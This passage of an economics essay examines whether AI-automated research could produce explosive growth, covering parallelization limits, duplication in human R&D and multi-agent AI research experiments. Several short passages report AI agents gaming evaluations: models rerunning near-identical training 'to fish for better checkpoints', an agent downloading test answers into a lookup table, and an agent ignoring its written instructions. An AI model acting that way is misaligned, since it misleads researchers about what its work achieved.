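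Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the standard results still hold. If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but it takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

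A simplified version of the model shows how sensitive the outcome is. Let research effort grow in proportion to technology, as it does when better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Let the ceiling grow as A^π, so that a 1% improvement in technology raises the ceiling by π%. Once the ceiling limits research, the equation is

g ∝ (A^π)^λ × A^(−β) = A^(πλ − β)

Growth accelerates if πλ is greater than β. In the table, λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, so the return ratio is 1.5. The ceiling is assumed to limit research from the start. The first doubling of technology takes one year in every row.

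| π | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% shorter | 5.2 years | Explodes, reaching infinity after 6.3 years |
| 0.8 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | Explodes, reaching infinity after 14.9 years |
| 2/3 | The same | 10 years | Stays exponential |
| 0.5 | 9% longer | 15.2 years | Slows down |

The dividing line is two thirds because, with these constants, research input has to grow as A^(2/3) to keep the growth rate steady. If the ceiling rises faster than that, the growth rate rises.

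A ceiling also raises the return ratio, λ/β, needed for an explosion. Without one, the ratio must be above 1. If the ceiling limits research, the ratio must be above 1/π, which is 1.25 when π is 0.8 and 2 when π is 0.5. Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 for AI efficiency would therefore be high enough only if π were above 0.93. For Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89, π would need to be above only about 0.53.

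Past data can therefore provide stronger evidence against an explosion than for one. If the return ratio is below 1, this feedback loop can't cause an explosion, with or without a ceiling. A ratio above 1 doesn't settle the question, because the answer also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, which Trammell says economists have barely studied.

The ceiling would matter even in fields where nobody expects an explosion, because it can weaken the temporary burst of growth that follows automation. Suppose research input rises a hundredfold, but researchers can use only ten times as much as before. With a λ of 0.75, progress initially speeds up by a factor of 5.6, compared with 32 without the ceiling.

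### How automated researchers could get around the limit

If the ceiling holds back progress, automated researchers have a strong reason to raise it, for example by building better simulators or better ways to share results. The value of π is therefore partly a choice, because it depends on how much effort goes into such tools and how well they work. Trammell accepts this but points out that raising the ceiling is itself a research problem with the same limits on parallel work. For example, even a million researchers couldn't design a better coordination system in ten minutes.

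Trammell expects that switching from people to machines could also produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. New human colleagues need years of education and then time to learn about a project, whereas a new copy of an AI researcher can start with everything the existing copies know and share code and experiment logs with them directly.

In the simplified version, such a jump could postpone the problem for a long time. Suppose it leaves the ceiling ten times higher than research input. If π is one half, technology has to improve 100-fold before the ceiling limits research again. If π is 0.8, technology has to improve 100,000-fold, and AI software might reach physical limits before then. But automation would also multiply the number of researchers. If research input began just below the ceiling and then rose 1,000-fold while the ceiling rose 100-fold, the ceiling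 would limit research immediately.

A separate reply is that automated researchers could improve in quality as well as number. If ordinary researchers need ten rounds of experiments to solve a problem and better ones need only five, the better ones finish in half the time without any extra parallel work. Trammell mentions that AI systems might develop "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, much more quickly than people can. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, so a model that only counts researchers could underestimate the effect of automation.

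Using better researchers doesn't reduce duplicated work if they all think alike. Copies of the same AI model tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell regards this lack of variety as a severe limitation of today's models but expects developers to overcome it eventually, because artificial neural networks are much easier to alter than human brains. A team of AI researchers could then be more varied than a human team of the same size.

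AI researchers could also think faster, which would shorten the serial steps. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers design the chips they run on. Each time chips double in speed, the researchers work twice as fast and need half as long for the next doubling, so growth is hyperbolic even with a fixed number of researchers.

Ord notes that the real process would slow down long before speed became infinite, partly because of practical limits on how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips. Faster thinking shortens only the part of each step spent thinking. If researchers spend half of each step thinking and the other half waiting for an experiment or a factory, infinitely fast thought would at most double the pace.

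## How well human research has run in parallel

In the 1950s the US Air Force often had to choose between competing designs before anyone knew which would work. Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, modelled this choice in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He found the case for parallel projects clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was unsure which approach was best and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

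Suppose each approach has an independent 30% chance of success. Four attempts have a 76% chance of at least one success, and eight have a 94% chance. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) uses the general formula for this chance, 1 − q^N, where q is the chance that a single approach fails and N is the number of approaches. The fourth attempt adds about 10 percentage points and the eighth only 2.5. If success is worth $100 million, the eighth attempt is worth funding only if it costs less than $2.5 million.

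The formula is too optimistic if the approaches share a weakness. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all eight rest on the same false assumption, while each still has a 30% chance of success overall. The chance of at least one success falls from 94% to 78%, and adding more attempts cannot raise it above 80%.

### When a second attempt pays for itself

Nelson later illustrated the argument with a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one design, choosing a good one if it has one.

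*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) added the option, which Nelson had left out, of building prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good one. The table gives the expected results.

| Prototypes | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Five at once | $104 million | 42 months |
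| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

A second prototype is worth its cost because it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%. Further prototypes save time, but not enough to justify their cost. The project takes at least 40 months however many prototypes the Air Force builds, because nobody can finish a design before testing it. Building up to three in sequence is cheapest but takes about 19 months longer than building three at once.

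Scherer also studied searches in which success is much less likely, as in early drug research. In one example, each trial takes a year, costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success is worth $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the trials must run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. If they can run over two years, the most profitable plan is 174 trials, skipping the second batch if the first succeeds. This raises the chance of success to 83% and increases profits substantially, while a third or fourth round adds little.

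This result assumes that researchers learn nothing from failed trials. If they do learn from failures, they have more reason to run trials in sequence. They have more reason to run them in parallel if teams working at the same time help each other.

These models also suggest that research teams often run trials in sequence to save money, even when they could have run them together. A long chain of past experiments therefore doesn't prove that they had to be done one after another. If AI made each trial much cheaper, it would make sense to run more of them at once.

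### Duplication when nobody coordinates

A single funder can make sure that its teams try different things, but competing firms usually can't coordinate this way. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed for patents on the telephone within hours of each other in 1876. *Coordination frictions and economic growth* (Gabrovski, 2023) models an economy in which firms choose among equally promising ideas without knowing what their rivals have chosen, so by chance several may develop the same idea while other ideas go undeveloped.

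If there are x firms per idea, the share of ideas that at least one firm develops is 1 − e^(−x). With 100 firms and 100 ideas, firms develop about 63 ideas, and the other 37 firms duplicate someone else's work. Similarly, in Scherer's simulation of 100 random throws at a dartboard with 100 targets, about 36 throws hit a target that an earlier throw had hit.

The formula also gives a value of λ for each level of crowding.

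| Firms per idea | Share of ideas developed | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.03 |

In this model, λ falls as research becomes more crowded. If an economist measured λ when there were 0.7 firms per idea, they would get a value of about 0.7. Using the standard equation, they would then predict that ten times as many firms would make progress five times as fast. But the firms would develop only about twice as many ideas, because they would run out of new ones.

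That limit is temporary in Gabrovski's full model, because each idea firms develop opens up more than one new idea. The duplication also comes from secrecy rather than from the research itself. If 100 firms could agree on which idea each would pursue, they could develop all 100 ideas.

### Races to solve the same protein

Duplicated research is unusually easy to see in structural biology, which works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden until they publish. If two teams upload the same structure before either has published, they were almost certainly competing without knowing it.

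Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. These figures understate duplication because they leave out teams that lost to a rival before uploading anything. Still, being scooped is much rarer than scientists fear. Structural biologists in a survey estimated a 27% chance that a rival would publish first after they had submitted their own paper, but the rate in the archive data was 3%.

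Some of the duplicated work was still useful. Teams that lost early, after collecting data but before uploading a structure, often changed their projects. They took 1.4 years longer to upload than teams that lost later, and tended to add more structures or more analysis of what the protein does.

Racing can also lower the quality of the work. In a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished them more than two months sooner, and their quality, which the archive scores objectively, was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

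To check whether promising proteins were simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at federally funded groups that had less interest in publishing first. The link between promise and low quality was weaker in those groups' work, which suggests that competition was at least partly responsible. Other teams later made up most of the lost quality, but that usually required a new experiment. At $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this extra work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Anyone who measured progress by how soon the first result appeared would miss this cost and overestimate the benefit of having more teams.

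### New ideas in crowded fields

Crowding might slow a field even when nobody repeats others' work, because scientists can read only so much. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In larger fields, the list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 and the next year's was 0.25 in fields that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields that published 100,000.

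Chu and Evans also measured how disruptive papers were. A paper scores high when later papers cite it without citing the older work it built on. The share of papers with very high scores was 8.8% in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 3.6% in fields with 10,000 and 0.6% in fields with 100,000.

The shares fall steeply, but the number of highly disruptive papers still rises, from about 88 a year to 360 and then 600. A hundredfold increase in papers goes with roughly seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If the number of highly disruptive papers were a good measure of progress and the total number of papers a good measure of research input, λ would be about 0.4. It would also be falling, since the first tenfold increase in papers multiplies the number of highly disruptive ones by about 4 and the second by only 1.7.

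Both assumptions are doubtful. Overloaded readers may cite familiar papers out of habit while still learning from new ones, so citations could become more concentrated even if knowledge advanced just as quickly. Large fields also tend to be older. Chu and Evans found that size mattered even after accounting for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other explanations.

### The atomic bomb

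Crash programmes come closest to the sudden rise in research input that automation might bring. In their study of weapons development, Merton Peck and Scherer described three ways to speed up a project: adding more people, starting later steps before earlier tests are complete, and trying several approaches at once. The American atomic bomb programme is a famous example of the third.

The programme initially backed five ways of producing the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. It also developed two bomb designs that both worked, a gun-type device that used uranium and an implosion device that used plutonium.

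Scherer's account shows how hard it would have been to pick the winner in advance. The ranking of the five methods by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, the two favourites for separating uranium were gaseous diffusion and centrifuges. Centrifuges proved too difficult, and officials cancelled the planned plant in November 1942. Gaseous diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation, produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A programme that tried one method at a time might have spent most of 1942 on centrifuges before trying another.

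Some steps still had to wait for others. Workers had to build a plant, and the plant had to make enough material, before engineers could assemble a bomb. Despite enormous spending, more than three years passed between the cost estimates of May 1942 and the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

The programme shows that parallel work can save time when nobody knows which method will succeed. It doesn't provide a value for λ, because nobody knows how long a programme a tenth of the size would have taken. It is also a favourable case for parallel work, since the goal was clear and a single authority could assign teams to different methods.

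### Where forecasters get their values of λ

AI forecasters often set λ to 0.7. This is the "best guess" in the model behind Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which forecasts how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Other forecasters have since borrowed the figure.

The research that the model's website cites for λ points to values much lower than 0.7, so the choice of 0.7 rests a good deal on judgement. Trent Kannegieter (2023), in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, checked the citation, a 2020 paper on machine learning by Tamay Besiroglu. Besiroglu's estimates run from 0.02 to 0.13, and he contrasts them with a figure of about 0.2 from a statistical review of earlier studies by Tiago Neves Sequeira and Pedro Cunha Neves. With 1,000 times as much research input, a λ of 0.7 makes progress 126 times as fast, a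 λ of 0.2 makes it only 4 times as fast, and Besiroglu's range makes it 1.1 to 2.5 times as fast.

A reasonable argument supports an exponent above the published estimates. In a reply to Kannegieter, a commenter imagined AI that doubles researchers' speed by writing their code. The number of researchers stays the same, so there is no reason to expect more duplication, but the model applies the same penalty as if the number had doubled. A single exponent that covers both faster researchers and more researchers should therefore be higher than one that covers only more researchers.

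Kannegieter also argues that AI research is especially wasteful, because rival companies and countries duplicate each other's work and inexperienced investors fund hopeless projects. Another commenter pointed out that other industries have these problems too. However, excitement about AI may make the investment problem worse.

The choice of λ affects Davidson's forecast less than you might expect from the speedups. Kannegieter found that lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by five years, from 2040 to 2045, with the other settings at their best-guess values. With settings that assume faster progress, the delay is two or three years. This is partly because the model also includes rising spending on computing power, which improves AI even when extra researchers add little.

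### Applying the human record to machines

Estimates of λ based on human researchers could be too low for machines if they include the fall in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu describe. Suppose a field doubles its staff, the newcomers are 60% as productive as the existing researchers, and progress speeds up by 40%. Based on headcount, λ is 0.49. But useful research input has risen by only 60%, so the true figure is 0.72. The higher figure applies to identical copies of an AI researcher.

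Estimates from human research could also be too high, because most of them come from gradual growth. If research input grows by 4% a year, it takes about 176 years to rise a thousandfold, and in that time researchers gain better instruments, faster communication and new fields to work in. Automated research might grow as much within a few years, without most of those improvements.

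## What happens when many AI agents do research at once

Several teams have put groups of AI agents to work on the same research problem. An agent is an AI model that works through many steps on its own, for example by writing code, running it and deciding what to try next. The groups were small, usually eight agents or fewer, and most of the problems were narrow. Still, these experiments come closer than any record of human research to showing how much adding more automated researchers helps.

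### Why copies might work together better than people, or worse

Copies of the best AI model are equally capable and need no time to learn the project. They can also share complete logs of their work, including the failures that human scientists often leave unpublished. Trammell adds that AI models will presumably not leave a laboratory to start a competitor, so what one copy learns can stay available to the rest.

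A laboratory can also avoid some of the coordination by running fewer, more capable systems. If its chips can run 1,000 agents, it could instead run 100 and let each think ten times as long about every decision. This would reduce the number of pairs of agents whose work might overlap from 499,500 to 4,950. Human organisations can't do this, because nobody can merge ten scientists into one better scientist.

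The main drawback is that copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose N agents each estimate how promising an approach is, and the laboratory averages their estimates. If r is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the average is only as accurate as one from

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

agents whose errors are independent. If r is 0.2, a thousand copies are worth about five independent judges, and adding more copies can never take the figure above five. A much smaller group of people who trained in different places and disagree with each other might judge better.

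Copies also tend to have the same good ideas. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes five runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable tried to speed up the training of a small image-recognition program. In four of them, the agents separately arrived at some version of the same trick, which was to start training on small images and enlarge them later. The trick was good, and it wasn't in the competition's public record, but four different researchers might have found several ideas instead of one.

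Shared logs help only if the agents act on them. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran more than 220 automated experiments over twelve weeks on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. For one part, the agent had written instructions not to retest training for 100 passes through the data, which was known to cause a problem, but it did so at least six times. Agents also kept making tiny adjustments to approaches that had stopped improving results, until a person or a separate "critic" agent redirected them.

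Waiting for experiments to finish also limited the pace of research. In the more expensive of the two systems, each experiment took 9 to 19 hours, so an agent running them one after another could complete fewer than 20 a week, however quickly it thought.

### What eight workers achieved in AIRA2

The most detailed measurements come from *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team led by researchers at Meta. The team entered groups of agents in 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The score is the percentage of other entries that the agents' entry would have beaten, averaged across the contests.

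Each agent had its own GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI models. A central program stored every solution and its score. Whenever an agent became free, the program gave it an earlier solution to improve, favouring the better ones. In 15% of cases, it gave the agent two solutions to combine instead. No agent had to wait for a slower one to finish.

| Workers | Score after 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
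|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight, sharing nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Eight workers running for 3 hours use the same 24 GPU-hours as one worker running for a day. The eight scored 59.9 and the single worker 56.8. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that dividing the work made it less productive. At 144 GPU-hours, the gap widened to 7.5 points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a lone worker more easily gets stuck refining a mediocre approach, while a group keeps pursuing several.

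Going from four workers to eight made little difference. The group of eight led by 0.6 points after 24 hours and trailed by 0.5 after 72, and both gaps are far too small to distinguish from chance.

Eight workers that shared nothing improved quickly, then levelled off at about the score that a single worker eventually reached. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that parallel work without shared information only saves time. However, the eight workers also had no memory of their own earlier solutions, whereas the single worker could build on its previous work. The comparison therefore shows that building on earlier results matters a great deal, but not how well eight workers would do if each built only on its own results.

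### Reading the scaling law

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores of one, two, four and eight workers. With N workers running for t hours,

score = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

and the logarithms are to base 10. For one worker and 24 hours, g is 1.35 and the score is 57.4, close to the actual 56.8. The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed number of GPU-hours. For 24 GPU-hours it is roughly four workers for six hours, and doubling the budget calls for about 1.4 times as many workers, each running about 1.4 times as long. Extra workers and extra time are both useful, and neither fully replaces the other.

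These scores don't directly measure λ, the duplication exponent, because a score that can't exceed 100 has to flatten as it gets close, whatever happens to the underlying research. If every doubling of the group halved the share of rivals still ahead of it, the scores would run 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75, so steady progress would look like sharply diminishing returns. The remaining rivals are also the strongest, so the last few points are the hardest to gain.

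In the formula, g is the ratio of rivals beaten to rivals still ahead, and it has no upper limit. Going from one worker to eight at 24 hours multiplies g by 2.1 but raises the score by less than a third.

Comparing how long different groups take to reach the same score avoids the cap. According to the formula, eight workers need about 42 minutes to match what one worker achieves in 3 hours, which is 4.3 times as fast. They need 2.4 hours to match its score after 24 hours, which is 9.9 times as fast, and 4.3 hours to match its score after 72 hours, which is nearly 17 times as fast. These speedups correspond to λ values of 0.7, 1.1 and 1.35. Eight workers are less than eight times as fast on the easiest target but more than eight times as fast on the other two, because a lone worker's progress slows so much on harder targets.

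These values are rough. At 24 hours, the formula predicts a gain of about 4 points from doubling four workers to eight, but the measured gain was 0.6. It is also unreliable for larger groups. It implies that g would be less than three times as large for 8,000 workers as for eight, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a formula with diminishing returns before fitting it.

Kaggle contests are also an easy case for parallel work, since each attempt gets a clear score. Many winning solutions are public and may be in the models' training data, so some of the benefit of extra workers could come from having more chances to reproduce a known solution.

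### Sharing results and dividing up roles

If copies think alike, sharing their work could make them think even more alike. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of organising four agents to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a GPU. The agents worked separately, shared their findings, or shared their findings and had different specialised roles.

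The test used four kernels and two OpenAI models, the stronger GPT-6 Astra and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna failed on one kernel under every arrangement, which left seven of the eight comparisons. Sharing alone produced a faster kernel than separate work in five of them. In the other two, both with Luna, its kernels took 31% and 13% longer to run than those from separate work. Sharing combined with roles produced the fastest kernel in all seven, cutting running time by 1.9% to 27.5% compared with separate work.

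Zhou and colleagues anticipated that sharing could lead a whole team of agents to pursue the same uncertain diagnosis. In their system, the lead agent may pass an unsolved problem to only one other agent, but it may pass a well-supported finding to all the agents. Each agent then checks whether the finding applies to its own version before using it.

The experiment included only one run of each arrangement per kernel, so any single difference could be luck. But if the three arrangements were equally good, a particular one would win all seven comparisons only about once in 2,200 tries. The more serious limitation is that the team always had four members and the arrangements may not have used equal computing power. The experiment is evidence that organisation matters, but it doesn't show how the benefits change with team size.

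Specialised roles look less effective in Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026), *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*. In one arrangement, three agents separately proposed changes to a program that trains a small language model, and a coordinator tried to merge the successful ones. In another, three specialists took turns editing a single version before it was tested. With five minutes of training per test, the separate agents found seven improvements in 50 rounds and the specialists found three.

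The separate agents made repetitive improvements. They focused on one component of the model and kept shrinking it over many rounds, from four times a reference size to three quarters of that size. The specialists made more varied changes and sometimes altered several parts of the design at once, but their combined edits broke the program more often.

The seven-to-three result also overstates the separate agents' advantage. They could run up to four training jobs in a round, while the specialists normally ran one. Seven improvements from as many as 200 jobs is a lower success rate than three from about 50. All the jobs ran one after another on a single GPU, so rounds with more proposals took longer, and having three agents think at once did little to shorten the research.

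### Adding robots along with the agents

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoided that queue by giving each agent its own equipment. Each of their eight stations had a two-armed robot, a computer and an agent that wrote and tested the robot's control software. The agents worked on different ideas and copied successful code from each other. People first helped set up automatic ways to check each attempt and put the objects back. The agents then ran experiments without human help.

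In one task, a robot had to push a T-shaped block into position. One agent with one robot took about five hours to solve it, and eight such pairs took about two. In another, a robot had to insert pins into holes 4 millimetres wide. One pair took more than an hour and a half to become almost perfectly reliable, and eight pairs took about 40 minutes.

Eight times the resources therefore made the work about 2.5 times as fast in the first task and at least 2.25 times as fast in the second. Both correspond to a λ of roughly 0.4. The speedup may have been less than eightfold partly because the work required a fixed minimum of testing, since the target for pin insertion was 50 successes in a row. Coordination also took time and tokens. Xiao and colleagues found that agents in larger groups spent more of their time summarising what the others had done and less of it operating their robots. Token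 use rose roughly in line with the number of agents up to four, then much faster at eight.

Using more robots also increased the total robot time. One robot finished the first task in 5 hours, or 5 robot-hours, while eight robots took 2 hours, or 16 robot-hours. If robots were the scarce input, using eight would be an inefficient way to save three hours.

The value of 0.4 applies when the number of robots grows with the number of agents. Eight agents sharing one robot would almost certainly have done worse, and a programme that automated only the thinking would face that situation. Two tasks with three fleet sizes are too few to establish a general figure, but they show that λ can be well below 1 even when machines share everything they learn.

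### Numbers or judgement

Adding agents helps only if some of them can do the work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method teaches an AI model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the human method. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

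GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain over an existing baseline. A generous estimate is 35%, but that leaves out how much the method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Computing power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, because both models wasted some of it. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training that happened to score well.

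Newer models had probably learned about the human method in training, and they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got furthest by partly rebuilding it. Claude Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it too but gave up after several discouraging experiments. These models had the idea but lacked the skill to make it work or the judgement to persist with it.

More agents might still have helped if their attempts had differed enough. Owen and Bye describe single agents with large budgets, so we can't tell from their results whether hundreds of copies would have tried different methods or all failed for the same reason.

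Someone would also have to find the real successes among hundreds of reports claiming success, which gets harder as the number of reports grows. Suppose each change has no real effect, but chance moves its measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of 10 such results will look about 1.5 points better than it is, the best of 100 about 2.5 points, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A laboratory that runs more agents therefore needs stricter tests to avoid mistaking chance for a real improvement.

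AIRA2 shows the value of reliable testing. When its eight workers graded their own solutions, they scored 56.8 after 24 hours, the same as one worker whose solutions went to a separate, hidden test. In another trial, on 20 research tasks, the system beat the best published result on 11. Hambardzumyan and colleagues inspected the code and found problems with five of those successes. In one, the agent had downloaded the answers and built a lookup table from them.

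A better model often helped more than a larger or better-organised group. Replacing Google's Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 raised the 24-hour score of AIRA2's eight workers from 71.8 to 81.5, and with the newer model they reached 71.7 in 3 hours. In the kernel experiment, four copies of Astra working separately beat the best-organised team of Luna agents on every kernel. These results reflect general ability, since a stronger model may write better code as well as choose better experiments.

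Even the strongest public models are still weak at choosing well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. A laboratory that used such models to select among the results of thousands of similar agents could repeat the models' preferences.

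These limits may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Running more copies of a model adds little until the model can complete a research project, so tests on today's agents may understate the value of large groups of future agents.

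### Measuring progress against the number of agents

None of these experiments measures how the pace of progress on an open-ended problem changes as the number of agents grows from a few to thousands. Trammell proposes an experiment that would come closer, in which progressively larger groups of agents get the same amount of time to work on the NanoGPT training contest. Researchers could then see when additional agents start mostly to duplicate work or get in each other's way.

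Suppose ten agents cut the training time by 4% in a week, a hundred cut it by 8% and a thousand by 9%. λ would be about 0.3 between ten and a hundred agents but only about 0.05 between a hundred and a thousand, which would suggest that the group was close to its parallelization ceiling. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far researchers can raise that ceiling. Each agent would need the same computing power in every group, or a shortage of chips could look like a failure to work in parallel.

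Trammell also proposes checking whether past NanoGPT improvements depended on each other. Researchers could do this without a large number of agents, by adding a recent improvement to a much older version of the program and seeing whether it still helped.

Agents have already worked extensively on NanoGPT, though not in the form of either test. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two agents working on a version of the contest where the aim is to train the model in as few steps as possible. Over two weeks they made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. The better agent reduced the number of steps to 2,930, compared with a human record of 2,990.

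A larger study, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covers 153 runs by 18 models, with eight GPUs per run. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows large differences between models on the same hardware. Claude Fable 5 got down to 3,010 steps after one day, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.8's result after three days. Fable 5 then continued for more than a week and reached 2,726.

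The study compares models and doesn't vary how many agents work together. But Prime Intellect ran each model several times, so picking the best of two, four or eight runs by the same model could show how much a group gains when its members share nothing. Measuring the gain from sharing would require new experiments.

Even a complete set of NanoGPT results would cover only a problem where anyone can check an improvement by timing the training run or counting its steps. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents have made most of their progress on tasks like this, while much of AI research has no such measure. A thousand agents working on a question without one would also have to agree on which results to build on, and nobody has yet measured how well they can do that.

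## Inputs that grow with computation and inputs that grow with the economy

In the robot experiments, eight agents worked faster than one partly because each had its own robot. Better software can eventually let the same chips run eight thousand agents instead of eight, but it can't supply the additional robots. The effect of automating research therefore depends on how quickly the other inputs to research grow and how much research needs them.

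### From plentiful researchers to scarce information

Information is the input that most concerns Trammell and Korinek. Their argument starts from "learning by doing", economists' term for improvements that come from making and using things. For example, an engine designer learns from engines that fail in service, and a software company learns from its customers' complaints.

Research may need this kind of information as well as researchers, and the information may be a gross complement to research effort, so that extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of it. Since it comes from real economic activity, its quantity grows roughly in step with output. If all of this is true, automating research ends the shortage of researchers, but a lack of information eventually makes further progress by these "virtual Einsteins", as Trammell and Korinek call them, depend on economic growth.

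They suggest that AI itself may be an example. Generative AI improved quickly because developers found ways to use the internet, a pool of data that people had built up over decades for other reasons. Further large advances may require developers to gather, and keep updating, records of what people learn at work, most of which is not online.

### Which return ratio applies

A return ratio above 1 produces an explosion only if research input grows along with the technology it improves. Suppose the ratio for AI software is 1.5. If computation is the limiting input, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and progress accelerates. If the limiting input grows with economic output, doubling the software's efficiency doesn't relieve the shortage. When output grows by 3% a year, so does research input, and software efficiency can grow by only 4.5% a year in the long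 run.

Better software might raise output, and the extra output would generate more information. But that loop runs through the whole economy, where estimates of the ratio range from about one third to three fifths. Each round of improvement would then lead to a smaller one, and automating research alone would not cause explosive growth.

### Firms also buy chips out of output

Chips cost money too, so it may seem odd to treat computation as independent of output. Trammell and Korinek assume in their equation for automated research that capital, including chips, grows in step with output.

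The two kinds of input differ in how much a given amount of spending buys. If a company spends $1 billion a year on chips, the same budget will buy eight times as much effective computation once chips do twice as much computation per dollar and software is four times as efficient. But a delivery company that makes the same number of deliveries as last year gains about as much experience from them as it did last year.

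To put this in the research equation, let E be the effective computation that a unit of output can buy. If computation is the limit,

g ∝ (E × A × L)^λ × A^(−β)

If research is limited by an input that scales with output, E no longer affects growth. For example, with a constant workforce and a return ratio of one third (λ = 0.5, β = 1.5), growth then slows as technology advances. If E still mattered, growth would hold steady when E rose by 2% for each 1% rise in technology, and accelerate when E rose faster.

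Semiconductor efficiency alone has grown more than twenty times as fast as technology in general. If computing kept that lead and research needed only computing, growth would explode even at the low economy-wide ratio. The calculation is crude because computing might not keep its lead, but the margin is so wide that the exact ratio matters less here than which input limits research.

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress, and estimates the chance that each could sustain acceleration by itself. The chance is about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. Software and chip design both raise E. Producing more chips takes factories, so automating research alone does least to start the loop that Forethought considers most likely to succeed.

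### Five years of fast computation and slow growth

Suppose effective computation triples every year while output grows by 3%. Tripling is a plausible assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites one estimate that better algorithms alone have cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of three each year, and another that the total number of chips, adjusted for their power, has grown 3.3-fold a year.

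After five years, effective computation (C) is 243 times its original level and the output-scaled input (D) is 1.16 times its original level. Giving them equal weight, research input is

N = (½C^ρ + ½D^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ depends on the elasticity of substitution in the same way as before. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × D.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research input after 5 years | After 10 years |
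|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| ½ | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 63 |
| 1 | 17 | 282 |
| 2 | 69 | 14,900 |

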